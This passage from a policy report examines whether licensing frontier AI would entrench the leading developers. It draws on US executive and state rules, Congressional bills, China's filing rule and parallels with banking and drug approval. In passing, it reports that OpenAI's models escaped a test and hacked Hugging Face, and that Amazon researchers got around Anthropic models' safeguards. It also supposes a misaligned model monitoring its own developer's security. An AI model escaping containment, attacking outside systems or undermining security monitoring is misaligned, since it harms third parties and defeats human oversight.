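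So far the government has delayed releases but has not permanently refused any. Anthropic lost 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a full launch. At the 10 percent return assumed earlier, a 30-day delay reduces the value of future earnings by less than 1 percent. However, a frontier model loses its advantage quickly. If a free model catches up after 93 days, a 30-day delay takes up about a third of the developer's lead.

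That burden falls on the companies with the most capable models, so it might help the competitors behind them, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order will favour the leaders. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and names no other group. It also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no deadline for releasing a model to the general public. Companies that already have good access to officials could influence how these gaps are filled.

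A new company might also wait longer because officials do not know it, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval. Both known cases involved established companies, so neither theory has had a real test.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but several proposals would give the executive order's informal review a legal basis or replace it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would also set standards for the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). This could create a second market in which government permission matters. If few evaluators qualified, a small developer might have to wait for one or pay a high price.

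In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would apply to the most advanced models, and the American companies that have them are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. As reported, this is the proposal most like drug approval, except that companies would not need approval before every launch.

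Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI. Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that any federal law should replace the state rules.

### State laws that spare small companies

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and none requires permission to train or release a model. Large developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency as the principle all three share. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

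California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold, based partly on training cost, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that legislators replaced it with California's language in March 2026.

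At first these thresholds covered only three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, according to the United States Studies Centre. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The revenue test makes the law's burden on newcomers unusually light. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties. In the free-entry model, this company pays nothing extra to enter and bears the cost of the duties only after it succeeds. The law should therefore deter few founders, although Brookings reports a concern that companies will keep their training runs or revenue just below the limits.

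The exemption may change. California still has to decide which companies its rules should cover, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar laws. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Third Way notes that officials can also designate smaller models case by case.

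### China's filing rule

China has had a rule closer to a licence since 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register its generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. Loesel describes how a light registration requirement became a licence in practice, because officials began to withhold approval until a model met their standards for safety and political content. He opposes government review of models and presents China's experience as a warning to Washington.

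The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 44 followed in the first three months of 2025. The rule therefore did not limit the market to a few approved products.

However, these figures count services, and one company can register several. Many services also run on a model that another company trained. Far fewer Chinese companies, perhaps half a dozen, train models near the frontier.

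Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all produced leading open-weight models while the filing rule was in force. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models were on average seven months behind the American frontier from 2023 to January 2026. The rule might have contributed to that lag, but so might American limits on chip exports and the Chinese companies' much lower revenue. The rule covers the whole country, so there is no province without it to compare with the rest.

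### What AI companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. No American law has gone that far, and the companies' later positions have been less consistent.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, as Fortune (2025) reported when the governor signed it. According to Wharton, OpenAI and Meta saw some merit in the bill but did not endorse it. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed it. The legislature had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

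The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also objected, although SB 53 does not apply to most of the start-ups such firms invest in. It objected partly because the law added to a growing precedent for state regulation of AI. An investor in small companies may reasonably worry about where the thresholds will be in five years.

OpenAI changed its position in 2026. In June, according to Just Security, an executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, after its own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

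Anthropic seemed to move the other way in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. States could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft does have better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

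Stigler's theory predicts that leading firms will ask for rules that keep newcomers out. Altman's proposal fits it best, since a licence could shut out a rival, though the threshold would have exempted small companies. Anthropic's draft fits it poorly, because the bill would make it hard to block any model, including a newcomer's, and evaluators who certify themselves would probably be cheap to hire. Anthropic had lost two models to export controls four months earlier, so it had an obvious reason to want limits on the government's power over its own releases.

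None of these companies' proposals would cap the number of developers or impose a needs test. But the details of a mandatory evaluation could give a company a similar advantage, for example if only large laboratories can afford to prepare for the tests. Whether OpenAI's proposals would have this effect depends on what the evaluations require.

### Looking for an effect on entry

No study has yet isolated the effect of any of these rules on the number of AI developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had more computing power than their rivals at the end of 2025, five months before the executive order. The American rules of 2026 therefore cannot have created that lead, although they could help to preserve it.

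Entry near the frontier has not stopped since June either. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model. But Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, so its success is weak evidence about a start-up's chances. Ergo was also 175 days behind the best closed models at release and may not have been capable enough to need the government's attention.

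Nearly all of the rules apply to models rather than companies, so a developer that fails a review can stay in business and try again. The rules would probably affect the timing of releases and the size of training runs well before any company disappeared. For example, a cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP would suggest that developers were avoiding the state laws. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a cluster, because many developers do not disclose their training compute and Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

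The methods used to study banks will be hard to apply to frontier AI. Carlson and colleagues could compare many towns just above and below a population cutoff, but only a few AI companies have revenue near the $500 million cutoff. Researchers also compared states that repealed their branching laws at different times, but an AI developer can sell the same model in all 50 states, so a company in Texas with customers in California may have to follow California's law. If Congress overrides the state laws, even the limited differences between states will disappear.

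## Which patterns would carry over to licensing frontier AI

The history of banks, drug companies and reactor vendors helps predict the effects of an AI licence only where similar conditions apply. The table lists seven patterns from those industries and the condition each depends on.

| Pattern | Condition that produced it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a licence removes firms | The cost is large compared with what firms spend anyway | Not for the leaders, possibly for smaller developers |
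| A needs test or cap holds down entry | Officials can refuse newcomers and detect those who go ahead anyway | Only while training needs scarce chips |
| Many firms originate products and few sell them | Testing is expensive, and patents let small firms sell a discovery first | Mostly not |
| Rival licensors weaken limits | Applicants can get what they need from another authority | Yes for training, less so for sales |
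| Business moves outside the perimeter | Unlicensed substitutes are good enough for many buyers | Yes |
| Mergers shrink the industry | Larger firms have lower costs, and the law lets them merge | Probably |
| Crises harden the rules | The public sees serious harm and blames the industry | Probably |

### The cost of a licence and the cost of computing

In the free-entry model, a licence that costs L divides n + 1 by √(1 + L/F), where n is the number of firms and F is each firm's fixed cost. The effect on the number of AI developers therefore depends on how L compares with their existing fixed costs.

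Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equals about $40 billion a year. If half of that pays for answering customers' requests, as at OpenAI in 2025, the other half, about $20 billion a year, is a fixed cost. Developers further behind spend much less. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

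The cost of a licence is harder to estimate because nobody has settled the rules. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) cites estimates of $84 million and $100 million a year for a properly funded federal body to review frontier models. If compliance cost each developer as much as the higher estimate for the whole agency, each would spend $100 million a year. A very demanding licence might cost $1 billion a year, about twice what NuScale spent on its entire application to certify a reactor design.

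The next table applies both figures to the earlier example, in which the market had room for nine firms without a licence.

| Fixed cost per firm, per year | L as a share of F, if L is $100 million | Firms if L is $100 million | Firms if L is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.5% | 9 | 9 |
| $1 billion | 10% | 9 | 6 |
| $200 million | 50% | 7 | 3 |
| $50 million | 200% | 5 | 1 |

Even the heavy licence is only 5 percent of the largest developers' fixed cost, too little to reduce the number of firms, but it would have a large effect on smaller developers. Each row treats its developers as a separate market of identical firms. In reality, a small developer would also lose customers to large rivals whose costs had hardly risen.

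Delay could cost the leaders more than compliance. If a model earned all its profit in the 93 days before an open-weight model caught up, a 30-day review would have the same effect as raising the fixed cost by 48 percent, and would reduce the number of firms from nine to seven. That is an extreme case, because developers keep earning money from a model after others catch up, and Rasser expects a review to run largely in parallel with the testing that developers already do. The leaders would also lose less if followers learn mainly from released models, since the followers would have to wait for the release too.

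An exemption can remove most of the burden on small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A $100 million licence would then raise the fixed costs of a company just above that threshold by up to 10 percent, so some companies might keep their spending slightly below it. Splitting the research among subsidiaries would probably not work. Banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and evasion would be easy to notice because so few companies spend this much.

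### Enforcing a cap

A safety licence could limit the number of firms, as a cap or a needs test does, if officials had enough discretion. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) supports licensing but describes the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy. Without an agreed test, officials would have to decide case by case what is safe enough. The number of new AI developers could then depend on who was in charge, as the number of new national banks did under Comptroller Saxon.

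Critics of AI rules still use Stigler's airline example, as in the Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The limit on new airlines was easy to enforce because an airline can't operate in secret. The limits on new banks lasted because founders needed federal deposit insurance to attract customers.

The nearest equivalent for AI is access to computing power. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that frontier training uses so many chips that the companies renting them out might notice an unreported training run. Smith suggests that regulators could license each stage separately. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A developer without a licence would then struggle to rent enough chips.

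This control would weaken as training became more efficient. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that better algorithms can also improve performance, so advanced chips may not constrain developers in the long run. A cap could hold at the frontier, where developers need the largest data centres, while more and more unlicensed developers reached the capabilities that had first worried the government.

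American courts might also object to a cap. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the government could lawfully require approval for AI models if Congress authorised it. Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected and recommends building free-speech protections into any licence for them. Such protections usually include clear criteria and prompt decisions. A safety test could meet these requirements more easily than a judgement about whether the country needs another AI company.

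### Originators, sellers and the drug model

A small drug company can patent a promising drug and sell it to a large company that can afford the trials. In AI, the expensive training run comes before there is a finished model to test, and rivals can often copy a new training method once they understand it. So a small laboratory rarely has a partly developed frontier model to sell. Its most valuable asset may be its staff, and a larger company can hire them without buying the laboratory, as Microsoft did with most of Inflection's staff.

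AI could develop the opposite structure, with few originators and many sellers. Many companies already build products on someone else's model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies can change a model's risks by training it further or connecting it to other software, but may lack the expertise and information to test the result. If every altered version needed approval, most of the burden would fall on these companies.

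Carpenter and Ezell also have a more basic doubt about approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. They argue that frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions that make drug approval work.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that others can modify |
| Measurable risks | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage, which large trials can detect | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
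| Visible testing | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Private testing, with incomplete and inconsistent reports |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug | Secret or foreign development is possible, though large training runs may be detectable |

They think enforcement and measuring risk are the greatest obstacles, but that regulators could overcome them. The American drug law of 1906 let the government remove drugs from the market but not block them before they were sold. Approval became possible as testing methods improved, and crises pushed Congress to act. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can already constrain the development of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

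The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of large technology companies, draws a more favourable lesson from drug regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argues that the FDA is effective because it controls entry to the market, whereas fines are a minor expense for the largest technology companies. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite fits this argument, because companies have less reason to hurry with further research once they can sell a drug. Companies had promised 85 further studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

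Control over entry would give an AI regulator even more influence, because developers release new models so often that they would always need another approval. But newcomers would have to pass the same test as the companies that AI Now wants to restrain. Exempting newcomers until they reached a certain size would make entry easier for them. AI Now is wary of defining the regulated market too broadly, noting that Walmart would count as an AI company if the law covered every firm that builds AI systems for its own use.

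### Other countries as rival licensors

The founder of an American bank could apply to a state instead if federal officials were too strict. Similarly, a developer that could not get an American licence might train its models in another country. Carpenter and Ezell expect that places with lighter rules could attract laboratories and data centres.

Countries do not always compete for companies by loosening their rules. Europe used to test and approve drugs less strictly than the United States, but it moved towards American standards, and many observers now consider it stricter. One likely reason is that a drug company needs approval wherever it sells, so it gains little by moving its headquarters, whereas a bank founder needed only one charter. A licence to sell AI in the United States would therefore be harder to avoid than a licence to train it there, but it would not stop a company from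 training a dangerous model abroad.

Supporters of licensing hope that governments will coordinate their rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes similar licensing rules in each country, an international agency to monitor them, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that stay out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since governments slowed their spread by controlling uranium and plutonium. AI Frontiers counters that Chinese companies may eventually catch up because technical knowledge spreads.

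*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so there is little historical reason to expect them to hold back on AI. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than many national programmes, though countries would give up some sovereignty.

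Rasser proposes a more modest arrangement in which allied governments recognise one another's security reviews. A developer could then sell in several countries after a single review, which would reduce the cost of the licence and the incentive to look for a lenient regulator. But Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework lets developers share models with other governments. The arrangement would also leave out China, the main alternative to the United States. But developers would not necessarily find China more lenient, because it already withholds approval from some AI services.

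### Open-weight models and copying

Open-weight models could take business from licensed AI developers, as money market funds did from banks. These models are only months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for many customers, and most of the leading open-weight models come from China. If a licence made American models more expensive or their supply less reliable, some customers would switch.

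In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. FCC staff use vehicles with direction-finding equipment to search for illegal stations, and once shut down one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An open-weight model is even harder to stop, because it emits no signal and anyone can keep a copy. The comparison works better for running or modifying a model than for training one near the frontier, which still takes a large data centre.

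The government has the most control before a developer publishes a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so export controls can work only at certain points. The law may limit officials even at those points. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models.

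If Congress required approval before release, the requirement might discourage open-weight models even if the law treated them the same as closed ones. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, regulators wait longer when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a closed model if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall published weights.

It is also hard for a licence to prevent distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A licensed developer has to let customers use its model, and a competitor can pose as a customer and collect the answers. The competitor reaches a similar level without paying for all of the original research, or perhaps for a licence. Its model may also lack the original's safeguards. Copying helps followers more than leaders, so it would probably increase the number of developers just behind the frontier.

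Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer to this problem. They still want special rules at the frontier, where some risks would appear first or be most severe. Licensing at the frontier could also give governments a few months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure before similar capabilities became widely available.

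### Mergers without a licence

Thousands of American banks merged after states relaxed their branching laws, even though chartering had not become stricter. AI developers have an even stronger reason to merge. If two developers that each spend $20 billion a year on fixed costs merged and trained a single set of models, they would save up to $20 billion a year, whereas sharing one licence would save them $100 million.

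Carpenter and Ezell also see reasons to expect a few companies to dominate as training costs rise, although more efficient methods could allow smaller ones to enter. Antitrust authorities can block a merger, but they have less control when a company instead hires most of a rival's staff.

If the five largest American developers became three after Congress introduced a licence, the licence might have contributed little to the decline. Researchers would need to check whether the missing companies had merged, closed or been refused a licence, and whether newcomers had stopped applying. A cap on the number of licences would make the cause harder to identify, because outsiders could then enter only by buying an existing developer.

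Access to computing may matter more than the licence, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips partly from companies that develop their own models. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that laws covering only a few frontier companies will not solve market concentration that began in cloud computing, data and app stores. They propose a federal agency that would promote competition as well as require safety tests.

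### Rules that follow a disaster

Vaccine licences, the limits on new banks and the drug law of 1962 all followed disasters. Mark and Scher add that the US government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. A major AI disaster would probably lead to demands for similar regulation, especially if the public blamed a company that had ignored warnings.

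The American government has already restricted AI models without waiting for a disaster. According to Rasser, the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models followed a private report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

The effect of a crisis on the number of developers is harder to predict. The bank failures of the 1920s and 1930s led to limits on new banks, but may also have helped to loosen branching laws. An AI disaster could both reduce investment and lead to stricter rules, and researchers would then struggle to separate their effects. Strict rules also do not always last, as Saxon's chartering policy and the recent changes to reactor licensing show.

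Mark and Scher want the legal basis for approval in place before a disaster happens. If an AI were more capable than people and misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, people might be unable to recover from a disaster it caused. But Mark and Scher warn that agencies may make rules too slowly for AI.

### Would a licence protect the leaders?

Wheeler makes the most direct argument that licensing would limit competition in frontier AI. He oversaw more than three million radio spectrum licences at the FCC, and concluded that commercial licensing had shut out competitors and enriched the licence holders, who then used their political power to weaken the duties that came with the licences.

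The government has to limit spectrum licences, however, because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other. Wheeler notes that AI models are not scarce in this way. His experience is therefore better evidence against capping the number of licences than against licensing every developer who passes a test. Smith, who favours licensing, agrees that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

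Wheeler wants a new agency to set and enforce standards for everyone who offers AI, instead of requiring a licence. This would avoid giving a few companies a privileged status, but could be harder on small developers than a licence that exempted them. In the free-entry model, a standard that costs $100 million to meet has the same effect as a licence that costs the same amount.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to large AI companies rather than to individual models, because a model's training compute is a poor measure of its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although it was much smaller. It is also hard to define what counts as a new model when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A rule that applied only after a developer discovered a dangerous capability would discourage developers from looking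 for one.

Regulating companies rather than individual models would make AI licensing more like banking than drug approval. The cost would depend less on how many models a company released. If a licence cost $100 million, a company with ten models would pay $10 million per model, while a newcomer with one model would pay the full $100 million for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would protect newcomers from this at first. They describe options ranging from public reporting to the kind of oversight nuclear plants receive, but do not say whether the rules should include a licence.

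Some supporters of strict regulation prefer continuous supervision, as in banking. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bank supervisors can demand internal documents and question employees at any time. Supporters argue that AI needs similar supervision because a developer's safety can change quickly between releases, and because a developer may use its most powerful models internally before anyone outside sees them.

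Such close supervision is practical only with a small number of companies. Assigning 20 supervisors to each developer would take 100 people for five developers and 1,000 for fifty. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, had roughly 30 staff in mid-2026. An agency could supervise only the largest developers, but it would also have a reason to prefer an industry with few developers.

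Supervisors may also come to share the companies' views, particularly if they hope to work for them later. Bank regulators try to prevent this by moving supervisors between banks and restricting the jobs they can take after they leave. Even if such rules worked for AI, officials would know the established developers better than newcomers.

How a regulator is funded can also affect its independence. AI Now cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and argues that negotiating these fees gives the industry influence over the agency. Rasser would fund an AI regulator from taxes for similar reasons. Five developers could easily cover a $100 million annual budget through fees, but an equal share of $20 million would be a heavy charge for a small developer.

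AI companies are already trying to shape the rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. That summer, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

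Stigler's theory would predict support from the leaders and opposition from companies trying to catch up. Google, OpenAI and Meta fit that prediction, but Musk was in favour even though his company is also behind. Ramzanali and Lenhart object to the proposal mainly because FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version without such an agency would be weaker, and the companies that ran it could have more freedom to set terms that suited them.

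Rasser answers warnings about capture by comparing a new agency with the present system, in which a private report from Amazon led the government to restrict a competitor's models without independent checks or a public explanation. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published findings and several competing evaluators. These would make favouritism easier to detect, but they would not stop an honest agency from setting tests that only large companies could afford. Rasser also argues that companies can at least plan for a scheduled review. The model of copper mining supports this point, since uncertainty alone can keep firms out of a market.

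### Few firms can make many attempts

Even a licence that greatly reduced the number of developers might not make AI much safer, because a single company can train and deploy many dangerous systems. The table applies the formula from the start of the report to an invented industry.

| Case | Developers | Dangerous training runs each | Risk per run | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 12 | 2 | 2% | 38% |
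| Fewer developers, who use the others' chips | 4 | 6 | 2% | 38% |
| Fewer developers, and the others' chips stay idle | 4 | 2 | 2% | 15% |
| The same developers, taking more care | 12 | 2 | 1% | 21% |

In the table, the risk falls only when the total number of runs falls or each run becomes safer. A licence could achieve either without reducing the number of companies, for example by limiting the largest training runs or requiring better security.

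Runs by the same company may share a flaw, so four developers with six runs each could in practice have a somewhat lower chance of at least one disaster than twelve developers with two each. But with fewer developers, a single undetected flaw could affect more systems at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a misaligned model that a developer uses to create new models or monitor its own security.

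Combining models matters as well as training them. Developers can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a group is necessarily safer than one large model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

The stage at which the licence applies determines how many of these attempts a regulator sees. Smith warns that a licence covering only release would miss dangers during training, such as the theft of a powerful model from a poorly protected data centre. It would also miss a model that a company never releases but uses internally, perhaps to trade on financial markets or carry out AI research. To limit those risks, the regulator would have to track training runs and internal use at each company, even if there were only a few companies.
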